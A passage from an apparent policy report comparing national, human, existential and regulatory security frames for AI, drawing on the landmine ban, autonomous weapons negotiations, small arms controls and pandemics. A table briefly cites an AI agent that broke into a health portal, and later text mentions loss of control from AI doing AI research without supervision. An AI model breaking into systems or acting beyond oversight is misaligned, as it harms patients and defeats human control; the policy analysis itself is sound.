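Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang compared the language of AI policy more systematically in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). They collected official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023–2025, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. A program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared together. For two terms x and y, the standard measure of how strongly they attract each other is

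$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

where p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. Guo and Zhang dropped most of the weak links and mapped the rest as a network. In this network, a term's degree centrality is the share of other terms that it links to. Its eigenvector centrality is higher if those other terms are themselves well connected.

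| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generative synthesis" (0.484) |
| Strongest link to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

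Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that engineers should make reliable, and China as a service that must not disturb social order. They think this explains failures of international coordination better than rivalry does. This claim goes too far, because American restrictions on chip sales to China show that the two countries do compete for the same thing.

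Some of the study's figures bear on the comparison between national and human security, although it was not designed to make that comparison. "Fundamental rights" has a degree centrality of 0.306 in the EU texts. In the American texts "right" reaches 0.367 and "privacy" 0.347, close behind "risk". Both governments therefore wrote a good deal about protecting individuals. In the Chinese texts *anquan* is closest to "stability", which is consistent with the political aims of China's security doctrine, although "rights/interests" comes third at 0.225.

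The American result about safety is weak. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, which is the number a single use produces as a 15-word window moves across the text. Two words used about once each can't show how American officials understand safety. The European link is much stronger, since "health" appears in 975 windows. The American texts also include Biden's revoked executive order, so the network partly describes a policy that no longer exists. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from enforcement, and that they left out smaller countries.

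### Characteristic blind spots

Each frame tends to have the blind spots below, but an official who knows about them can correct for them. The last column gives an example from the cases above.

| Frame | What its users look for first | What they tend to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Hostile states, theft and lost advantage | Harm without an enemy, harm to foreigners, and harm by their own state | Chatbot users; the children in Minab |
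| Human security | People who have suffered severe harm | Near misses, dependence on a rival, and the military cost of restraint | An agent that broke into a health portal but took no patient records |
| Existential security | Anything that could end civilization or the species | Harm that humanity would survive, and the burdens of prevention | The invented hospital error, which scores zero |
| Ordinary regulation | A company that has broken a rule | Dangers that no rule covers yet, and governments beyond the reach of the courts | The 83 days before OpenAI told Australia |

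## Whether rules can work without the great powers: landmines and autonomous weapons

Human security advocates have one famous success in limiting a weapon, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention. It forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or trips a wire. Most of the world's governments joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Campaigners now want a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, so it matters how the mine ban came about and how well countries have kept to it.

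The landmine ban is the model case of humanitarian disarmament, which means banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than their effect on the military balance. When Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear missiles, they counted warheads so that neither would gain an advantage. A humanitarian treaty doesn't need that balance, so in theory a state can accept it even if its rival refuses. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has cast serious doubt on that theory.

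### How campaigners and small states got a ban

Until about 1990 most governments regarded landmines as ordinary weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, set rules for how armies laid and recorded mines but let armies keep them.

Doctors did much to change this. In 1991 Robin Coupland, a surgeon with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and a colleague published an analysis of 757 mine patients in the *British Medical Journal*. Patients who had stepped on a buried mine often lost a foot or a leg, and needed a great deal of surgery and blood. That year, researchers from two human rights groups estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. This evidence showed that the harm came from the way a mine works. Either a soldier or a child can set one off, and it stays armed after the war ends,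 so even a well-trained army that followed every rule about laying mines could still maim farmers ten years later.

Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. By 1997, when it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, it had more than a thousand member groups. The campaign used the medical evidence to press one government after another for a ban, and Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that the campaign reversed the burden of proof. Once campaigners tied mines to the old rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, generals had to show why they needed a weapon that harms both indiscriminately.

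The campaigners' first chance to change the law came when the CCW's members met in 1995 and 1996 to revise the rules on mines. The CCW works by consensus, so any member could block a ban, and the members agreed only on technical limits. Outside marked and guarded areas, armies could lay only self-destructing mines. At most 10 percent could fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. An army that laid 10,000 such mines could leave 1,000 unexploded after a month and ten still live after four months, and a farmer would have no way of knowing which ten. The rules let rich armies go on treating mines as legitimate weapons, but poor armies could hardly afford the type required.

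Canada then left the consensus forum. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even Canada's allies by ending a conference in Ottawa with an invitation to return in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. The new process had no veto, because only governments that already accepted the aim would write the text, and a two-thirds majority could outvote the rest at the final negotiations in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. The other governments refused, and the United States didn't sign. In December, 122 governments signed the ban. The CCW still has no ban on antipersonnel mines, which is good evidence that little would have happened if Canada had stayed inside it.

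The refusal to make exceptions kept the United States, which has the world's strongest army, out of the treaty, but it also made the rule easy to apply. A mine of the banned type in the ground is enough to establish a violation, so nobody has to test failure rates, and a village deminer can report the mine as well as a weapons inspector can.

These steps worked in unusually good conditions. The Cold War had ended, and few European armies expected to defend a border. But the same method worked again in 2008, when a group of states led by Norway agreed outside the CCW to ban cluster munitions.

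### What the ban has achieved

The treaty took effect on March 1, 1999. ICBL-CMC (2025), the present form of the campaign, notes that the treaty also obliges members to clear mined land and help victims. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, 94 member states have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Destroying stocks is better evidence of commitment than a signature, because an army can't quickly replace the mines. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010, and both still have stocks.

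The treaty now has 162 members, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, a British demining charity that was one of the campaign's six founders. About 35 states are outside the treaty. Its members and their donors have also paid for a great deal of demining. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

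The casualty figures are less encouraging. The table gives the number of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives, as first reported in the yearly editions of *Landmine Monitor*.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,000 |
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2016 | 8,605 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties fell by more than 60 percent in the treaty's first 14 years. Wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere then undid most of the improvement. At least 1,955 people died in 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84 percent of the year's casualties were civilians.

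The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. Neither country has joined the treaty, and together they account for half the world total. The treaty does not explain the whole difference in casualties between members and non-members, because governments at war are less likely to join. Many of the Syrian casualties came from old explosives that people found when they returned home after the Assad government fell. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) connects the 2025 total with new use, production and acquisition of mines, which fits Myanmar better than Syria.

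The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and from homemade mines, which armed groups lay whatever treaties governments have signed. In 2024 homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties, more than any other type. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, so the part of the problem that governments control most directly has also been getting worse.

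### Stigma or low military value

Campaigners argue, with some evidence, that the treaty changed even the states that never joined, by making mines shameful. From the middle of 2024 to October 2025, *Landmine Monitor* named only four governments outside the treaty as users: Russia and Myanmar, which laid mines extensively, and Iran and North Korea, which laid them along their borders. More than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor* now lists 12, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. The United States, Israel and Egypt never joined the treaty but aren't on the list. American forces hardly used antipersonnel mines during two decades of fighting in Afghanistan.

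A skeptic would say that these armies gave up a weapon they didn't need. The ICRC asked a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, to study the use of mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996) found no case in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. The ICRC already supported a ban, but dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the findings. Mines also endanger an army's own troops when it attacks quickly and far from home. The US stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty.

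A government will use mines if it expects the military benefit to outweigh the political damage. It may refrain because the stigma is strong, the benefit is small, or both, so peacetime behavior can't settle this argument. The most informative cases are those in which the benefit suddenly rises.

The war in Ukraine is such a case, and it supports the skeptics. In November and December 2024 the US announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which seem to have ended its 32-year export moratorium. A photograph in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) shows survivors protesting, but the transfers went ahead. Stigma probably restrained states outside the mine ban treaty as long as mines were of little use to them. That restraint still mattered, because it kept mines out of many small wars in which commanders would otherwise have laid them from habit.

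### The withdrawals

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces should be free to choose their weapons. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia, followed in April. It had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports a growing military threat from Russia as the reason for all five withdrawals. The withdrawals have since taken effect and are the first in the treaty's history.

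Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war at that point, the withdrawal is delayed until the war ends. The drafters included this clause because a ban that lapsed whenever fighting started would be worthless. In the summer of 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty, which *Landmine Monitor* calls unlawful. *Landmine Monitor* also found increasing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, though the scale is unclear. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) treats such use as a grave breach.

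Ukraine's reasons are easy to understand. Russia isn't bound by the treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively since February 2022, and some military analysts think Ukrainian mines could help slow its advance. The treaty has never banned mines meant for vehicles, so an army that leaves it mainly gains the ability to stop infantry and to keep enemy engineers from clearing antivehicle mines by hand. That advantage is real on a long front with too few soldiers, but smaller than the public argument about minefields sometimes implies.

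Five of the six NATO members that border Russia by land have withdrawn. Norway, the sixth, is still in, but its border is much shorter and it helped create the treaty. A Russian threat has therefore made withdrawal very likely but not inevitable. None of the treaty's other members has left, and new ones are still joining, most recently Lebanon. The withdrawals may still weaken the stigma more than five departures normally would, because the five are stable democracies that acted nearly together, which makes it less embarrassing for the next government to leave. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, an editor of *Landmine Monitor*, said that a few states were threatening the "continued health of the convention."

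The withdrawals also create a difficulty for advocates of human security, who usually emphasize future civilian victims, such as a farmer who steps on a mine in 2040. An Estonian could reply that Russian occupation also threatens her life and freedom, and that a weapon that helps prevent it protects her. Human security allows both arguments. The choice between them depends on how much antipersonnel mines add to the defense of a border, and neither the ICRC's study of 26 conflicts nor the fighting in Ukraine has settled that for a country with modern drones and artillery.

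### The campaign on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons began as a deliberate follow-up to the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that included several veterans of the landmine campaign, started work in 2013. The coalition began with experience and contacts that the earlier campaigners had to build up, but it had no hospital records of injuries to use as evidence. Hardly any autonomous weapons existed in 2013, so campaigners had to argue from what such machines might do.

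There is more evidence now, but it is hard to use. The best-known case of civilian deaths involving military AI, the strike on the school in Minab, would probably fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. If a person approved the target, the weapon did not select it by itself. Surgeons can recognize a mine injury, but they cannot tell from a drone injury whether the drone chose its own target or a soldier steered it.

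Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade, and since 2017 in a formal group of experts. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the group has agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible because responsibility can't be transferred to a machine. Support is also growing for a two-tier treaty that would prohibit weapons that can't be used lawfully and place limits on all the others.

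In 2025 the experts spent ten days going through a draft, and got stuck on several expressions:

- **"Lethal."** China, Israel, Russia and the US want the text to cover only lethal weapons. Most states want to delete the word, because a system that blinds people or destroys a water plant might otherwise escape the rules.
- **"Identify."** India, Japan and Singapore would include only systems that identify, select and engage a target by themselves, partly to keep guided missiles out. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, think that selecting already includes identifying, and that the extra word might make the rules too narrow.
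- **"Context-appropriate human control and judgment."** Most states accept this phrase. Austria and Pakistan consider such control an implicit requirement of existing law, whereas the US regards it as useful guidance.

Bruun and colleagues say these disputes arise because states have a stake in which weapons the rules will cover. If a treaty covered only weapons that perform all three functions, for example, a manufacturer could move identification to a separate computer and claim that the weapon itself was exempt. The landmine negotiators also argued about definitions, but they were defining an object, whereas a change of software can switch the same drone from autonomous operation to human control.

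Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly has adopted three on lethal autonomous weapons.

| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2025 resolution, which 164 states supported, only asked the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations." It did not call for a ban, and unlike the 2024 resolution it set up no new meetings. Which states opposed it matters more than how many did. The US, which had voted in favor in 2024, voted against, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained.

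Poland also abstained. In September 2025, 42 CCW members declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Finland and Norway were among them, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not. Most of the governments that left the mine treaty for fear of Russia therefore did not join the declaration, as one would expect if the same military worry lies behind both decisions.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

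The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The last good opportunity was the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, which ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US, Russia and other major military powers blocked the mandate under the consensus rule. The US preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and also raised procedural objections.

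The conference instead gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide afterward whether the text should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward." That is generous, though the new task goes a little further than the old one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a diluted mandate. Three days later, Secretary-General António Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

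Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. In 1996 a similar disappointment led Canada to pursue a landmine ban outside the CCW. Bruun and colleagues mention that states could also negotiate on autonomous weapons elsewhere, through the General Assembly or outside the UN, but found that most states still considered the CCW the best forum. Even the seven countries that led the push for a binding text in November, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for it as a protocol to the CCW.

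Their caution is reasonable. A mine ban without the great powers could still achieve a lot, because its members had more than 55 million mines to destroy. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the US, Russia, China and Israel would leave out several of the countries with the most advanced ones, though it could still set a standard, and members could refuse to buy or host such weapons. But staying also has a downside, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028. The same governments can block a binding protocol then, and armies will have had two more years to come to depend on these weapons.

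### What made landmines tractable

Features of landmines themselves helped the mine ban a good deal. The table lists these features and whether autonomous weapons and advanced AI share them.

| Feature | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons | Advanced AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors or investigators can trace injuries to it | Yes | Rarely | For some harms |
| Most owners can do without it | Yes, in peacetime | No | No |
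| Outsiders can recognize a violation | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| It has no civilian use | Yes | Partly: the parts and software do | No |
| The technology changes slowly | Yes | No | No |
| Restraint protects people even if rivals refuse | Yes | Partly | For some harms |
| Small and middle-sized states hold large stocks of it | Yes | Partly: cheap drones are spreading | No |
| One short demand covers the problem | Yes | Partly | No |

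Visible victims are probably less essential to a ban than the landmine case suggests. In October 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to a protocol banning lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. The US, Russia and China all joined it. There were almost no victims to photograph, but few generals badly wanted the weapon. Military value therefore looks more important than victims, and it makes a general ban on autonomous weapons much less likely. Drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link are among the things armies now want most. Governments regulated the sale of small arms through the Arms Trade Treaty, rather than banning them, because no army would give them up.

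A narrower rule would have better prospects. The ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and only limiting the rest. A ban on targeting people would still let armies use autonomous systems against missiles and tanks, where they are most useful and fewer civilians are likely to be nearby. It would also extend a principle that 162 states have already accepted by banning antipersonnel mines, which are in effect very simple autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and no human chooses who that will be. Verification would still be difficult, because a camera that can find a tank can usually find a person too.

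Advanced AI in general has almost none of the features that made mines easy to ban. Companies and governments want it badly, and the same model can write a school lesson or attack a hospital's computers. A ban on mines is simple to state, but the nearest equivalent for AI would have to specify which capabilities or uses it forbids. It would soon resemble the 1996 technical limits on mines, with thresholds that experts would argue over and revise every year.

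Whether a partial agreement helps depends on the harm. A country that removes its mines makes its own farmers safer, whatever its neighbors do. Similarly, a country that stops its police from using facial recognition at protests, or makes chatbot companies protect children, helps its own people at once and doesn't need American or Chinese consent. For harms like these, the Ottawa method could work, and ordinary national laws may do even better. A partial agreement offers much less protection against loss of control. If 160 countries forbid AI systems to do AI research without human supervision, and one company in a country that hasn't joined goes ahead, the 160 are hardly safer than before.

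The leading AI companies are nearly all in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two countries would bind few of the developers of the most capable systems. Some smaller places do have leverage over the hardware supply, since Taiwan makes the best chips and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The core group had less leverage over American mines. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense, and the Netherlands has mostly aligned its export controls with US policy, so neither is likely to use its leverage against the United States to support a humanitarian rule.

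## Controlling goods that states and firms want: small arms

Small arms are a better guide than landmines to what happens when governments try to control something they want to keep, because most armies could do without landmines but none will give up its rifles. Small arms are weapons that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and assault rifles. Diplomats usually discuss them together with light weapons, such as mortars and portable missiles.

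Police officers, soldiers and hunters all use guns lawfully, so a total ban is not feasible. Factories in dozens of countries make them, and a rifle will fire for decades if kept dry. It is also easy to resell. An army may buy a rifle legally, but a corrupt storekeeper may then sell it to a broker, who sells it to a militia the manufacturer has never heard of. Many governments also see the trade as useful because it arms their allies and supports their industry.

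Guns also kill far more people than mines do. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project on causes of death, estimated that guns killed about 251,000 people outside war in 2016, up from 209,000 in 1990, although the rate per person fell. Half of the 2016 deaths occurred in six countries in the Americas. One of them, the United States, had nearly 47,000 gun deaths in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and more than half were suicides. Export rules do little to prevent suicides with guns bought locally.

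### What governments cut in 2001

The UN held a conference on small arms in New York in July 2001. Its official subject was the illicit trade, but most illicit guns start out as legal ones, so the early drafts covered legal sales too. The United Nations' *Draft Programme of Action* (2001), which the chairman of the preparatory committee circulated that January, would have committed governments to:

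- supply small arms only to other governments
- license private owners, and seriously consider banning private ownership of military weapons such as assault rifles
- establish export criteria for all states
- negotiate a binding agreement on arms brokers
- publish information on who makes, exports and imports small arms

The final Programme of Action contained no firm commitment on any of these points, according to Small Arms Survey (2002), a research group in Geneva. The non-binding programme encouraged governments to have manufacturers mark each weapon, to look after their stockpiles and to make illegal production and trade a crime.

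The United States did the most to remove the first two items. The Arms Control Association's *UN Small Arms Conference Approves Modest Plan* reports that John Bolton, who led the US delegation, objected that the draft conflicted with Americans' constitutional right to bear arms and would stop governments from supplying rebels who were defending themselves. Many African and Latin American states wanted much tougher, binding rules. But the conference worked by consensus, and the United States conceded only a later review conference, according to the Arms Control Association. China also opposed broad bans, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Fall 2001 Update* (2001).

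The two sides of the argument over arming rebels do not correspond neatly to national and human security. The US government's International Information Programs office made the American case on humanitarian grounds, arguing that victims of a genocidal government may need weapons to defend themselves. An advocate of human security could agree, though the same rifles might be used against other civilians ten years later. A rule that only governments may buy arms would also have suited any government, including a repressive one, that faced a rebellion.

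### The Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners had meanwhile been working to restrict legal sales. In 1997 a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners proposed a code that would in effect have embargoed any country that fell short on democracy, human rights or openness about military spending. Small Arms Survey (2014) explains that this was too ambitious. In 2001 a group of charities circulated a version based on obligations that states had already accepted. Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of small arms groups launched a public campaign in 2003, and Britain, Kenya, Japan and four other countries brought the idea to the UN in 2006.

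Negotiations failed in 2012, partly over ammunition, human rights criteria and, again, sales to non-state groups. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a revised text. Supporters of the text took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a majority vote on April 2. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014. It covers weapons ranging from pistols to warships, but it still has no general ban on arming rebels. Its preamble acknowledges lawful private ownership.

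The treaty's main device is a test that a government must apply before it approves an export. Suppose a foreign police force that shot protesters last year orders 5,000 rifles. Under the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), an official in the exporting country would proceed as follows:

1. **Check the prohibitions.** She must refuse if the sale would break a Security Council arms embargo or another treaty. She must also refuse if her government knows that the buyer would use the rifles for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Last year's shootings may not prove that.
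2. **Assess the possible harm.** She considers whether the sale would support or undermine peace and security. She also considers whether the police could use the rifles to commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, or to help terrorists or organized criminals. She has to take violence against women and children into account.
3. **Assess diversion.** She considers whether the rifles might end up with someone else.
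4. **Look for ways to reduce the risk.** The two governments might, for example, agree on a program to supervise how the police use the rifles.
5. **Decide.** If there is still an "overriding risk" of one of the harms in step 2, she must refuse.

If the police shoot more protesters after she has approved the sale, the treaty only encourages her to reconsider.

The treaty doesn't define "overriding", and governments disagree about what it means. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse an export if harm was more likely than not, while New Zealand would refuse if there was a "substantial risk", according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status record. If the official puts the chance of serious abuse at 30 percent, she could approve the sale under the Swiss reading but may well have to refuse it under New Zealand's. The word could also mean that the harm must outweigh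 the sale's benefits to peace and security, in which case even a 70 percent chance might not be enough to block the sale. The exporting government makes this judgment about its own sale, and no outside body can overrule it.

### Members and reports

The treaty has 118 parties. They include 93 percent of European states but only 23 percent of Asian states, according to Solmirano (2026) in *Status of Participation*. Russia and India never signed. The United States signed in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. In 2020, eight of the 25 largest exporters were outside the treaty and accounted for 62 percent of recorded arms exports, according to Impakter.

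China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020. In *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bromund and Mosley (2023) argue that China wanted applause and never intended to change its behavior. They oppose the treaty, but outsiders can't easily check their claim because China's report for 2024 is confidential.

Parties must report their arms exports and imports every year. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, gives a reporting rate of 61 percent so far for 2025 and 87 percent for 2015, though late reports have raised the 2015 figure and so exaggerate the decline. The rate for 2015 was 72 percent at the same stage, and since 2016 the first count has stayed between 54 and 64 percent. Secrecy has increased more clearly, as governments withheld 8 percent of the reports for 2015 from the public and 30 percent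 of those for 2025.

The ATT Monitor, an independent project that tracks compliance, also checks whether a public report names the trading partners, the types of weapon and the quantities or values. Only 26 parties, or 23 percent, met its standard for 2024, the lowest share so far, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). The public reports for that year still recorded exports of 1.8 million small arms and light weapons, which is more information than the Programme of Action could have provided.

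### Whether fewer guns reach abusive users

Researchers have not established that the treaty reduced sales to governments or groups that abuse people, partly because the data are poor. *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading and its "Forensic" Use* (2019) describes an "enormous amount of uncertainty" even in the most reliable database of small arms transfers. Comparing members with non-members would also be misleading, because governments that were already careful about exports had less to lose by joining.

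The effect on national rules is better documented. The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* credits the treaty with prompting many countries to adopt or reform export laws. GCSP, a policy center in Geneva, found that exporting members have nearly identical criteria for assessing the risk of serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. But members with similar criteria can still make different decisions, and the Stimson Center found a "marked unwillingness" among members to hold each other to account.

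Several members of the Arms Trade Treaty have recently restricted arms trade with Israel because of the war in Gaza. Spain imposed an embargo, Slovenia banned the trade and Canada suspended new export permits. The ATT Monitor cautions that the treaty did not always motivate such decisions. The United States, which is not a party, also paused a shipment of heavy bombs to Israel in May 2024 because of the danger to civilians in Rafah, then reversed the decision. Public pressure and concern about a particular war may therefore explain much of the restraint.

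A British case tested whether courts could enforce the treaty. In September 2024 Britain suspended 30 licenses for arms exports to Israel but exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet. The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq argued that the exemption violated the treaty's prohibitions and its export test, which apply to aircraft parts as well as rifles. The government replied that leaving the F-35 program would have a "profound and immediate impact" on national security and undermine American confidence in Britain.

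In June 2025 the High Court accepted that Israel could use the fighter jet parts to breach the laws of war. But it ruled that the decision to supply them was for ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. That November, three Court of Appeal judges refused permission to appeal, according to *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal*, a statement by CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade, says the courts would not decide whether ministers had complied with the treaty because Parliament had never written it into British law.

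### Rifles, model weights and chips

The closest equivalents to small arms in AI are open-weight models and advanced AI chips.

| | Small arms | Open-weight models | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Factories in dozens of countries | A modest number of companies, mainly American and Chinese | Very few, with nearly all the best chips made in Taiwan |
| Cost of one more copy | The price of a rifle | Almost nothing | Often tens of thousands of dollars |
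| Lawful uses | Policing, defense, hunting | Almost any office or software work | The same |
| Passing it on | Easy, and hard to trace | Anyone can copy it | Possible, but large numbers need a data center |
| Control after the sale | Almost none | None | Possible, if the chip can report its location or switch itself off |

Both are dual-use, as small arms are, and both can spread through buyers who break no law. The comparison on resale fits chips best. A trading company can buy chips legally and sell them to a buyer the exporter would have refused, much as a broker does with rifles. The 2001 draft proposed a rule against reselling guns without the supplier's consent, and such a rule would make sense for chips. But it would not cover customers who rent computing power over the internet, because the chips never cross a border.

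Chips are easier to control than guns in most other ways. Few companies make them, so governments can find the sellers, and a data center is harder to hide than a crate of rifles because it needs so much power and cooling. Officials could apply something close to the treaty's export test to each large buyer. American controls mainly concern whether chips would strengthen a rival, so a friendly government that wanted to buy chips to track its critics might pass. It would probably fail a human security test, which would consider what the buyer does to people.

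The same test hardly works for open weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it, whereas a smuggler can pass on only as many rifles as he has. A company that publishes weights also has no particular buyer to assess, and users can remove the model's safeguards. A risk assessment is therefore useful only before release, and the Chinese models that worried the House chairmen have already been released.

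### What each frame would have predicted

Nobody used these four frames to record predictions about small arms in the 1990s, so judging the frames now relies partly on hindsight. Someone who thought in terms of national security would have expected governments to support rules against smugglers and reject any that restricted their own forces, their allies or the rebels they favored. That expectation fits the 2001 conference and the F-35 case well. It fits the recent embargoes on Israel less well, because some governments gave up sales mainly over harm to foreigners.

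Advocates of human security would have expected evidence of suffering to lead to stricter laws, and then to fewer guns in the hands of abusers. Laws did become stricter, as more than half the world's states have accepted an export test based on harm to people, but nobody has shown that abusers have fewer guns as a result. Advocates of ordinary regulation would have predicted that licenses, serial numbers and paperwork would spread slowly, with patchy compliance. This is probably the most accurate of the four forecasts.

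Small arms would have been a low priority for existential security, because rifles can't end civilization. For the same reason, even imperfect controls on them are worth having, since customs officers who stop half the smuggled rifles may save many lives. Stopping half the copies of a published AI model would achieve very little if the model could help someone design a virus able to kill everyone.

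## One danger framed both ways: pandemics

Governments have treated infectious disease both as a threat to states and as a threat to people, sometimes in the same meeting, so pandemics come closest to showing how the two frames compare on one hazard. But Ebola kills within weeks and AIDS over years, so a difference in how governments responded to them may come from the disease rather than the frame.

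### AIDS and Ebola in the Security Council

In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1308 (2000), its first on a health issue, which stressed that AIDS, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security." Nearly all the resolution's measures concerned peacekeepers, who were to get training, voluntary testing and counseling. The Council expressed only "keen interest in additional discussion" on treatment and care for everyone else.

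Speakers in the debate used both frames (United Nations, 2000). Britain's ambassador said AIDS could worsen political and ethnic tensions and so contribute to armed conflict. The delegates of Canada and Argentina called it a matter of human security. Namibia's ambassador said prevention was not enough, because governments without drugs could do little for people already infected.

At the time, drugs for one patient cost more than $10,000 a year in rich countries. Patients and doctors campaigned for cheap generic versions, and in February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year per patient. Two years later President George W. Bush announced an AIDS program worth $15 billion over five years, which the US government credits with saving some 25 million lives. The Security Council debate may have helped bring AIDS to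 the attention of presidents and finance ministers. But Bush presented his program as "a work of mercy," and it could not have treated nearly as many people at the old prices. The security frame therefore deserves some credit for drawing attention to AIDS, but much less for getting patients treated.

Ebola is a better case for the security frame. By September 18, 2014, the outbreak in West Africa had killed more than 2,600 people, according to Akst's *Ebola Outbreak Threatens World Security*. That day the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which had 134 co-sponsors, more than any earlier resolution, as Scrip's *Ebola* reports. The resolution declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security and asked governments for field hospitals, laboratories and aircraft (UN Security Council, 2014). The UN set up its first emergency health mission, the United States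 sent nearly 3,000 soldiers to Liberia, and British troops helped build hospitals in Sierra Leone. Even Médecins Sans Frontières, which normally keeps its distance from armies, had asked for military help because few other organizations could move so much equipment so fast.

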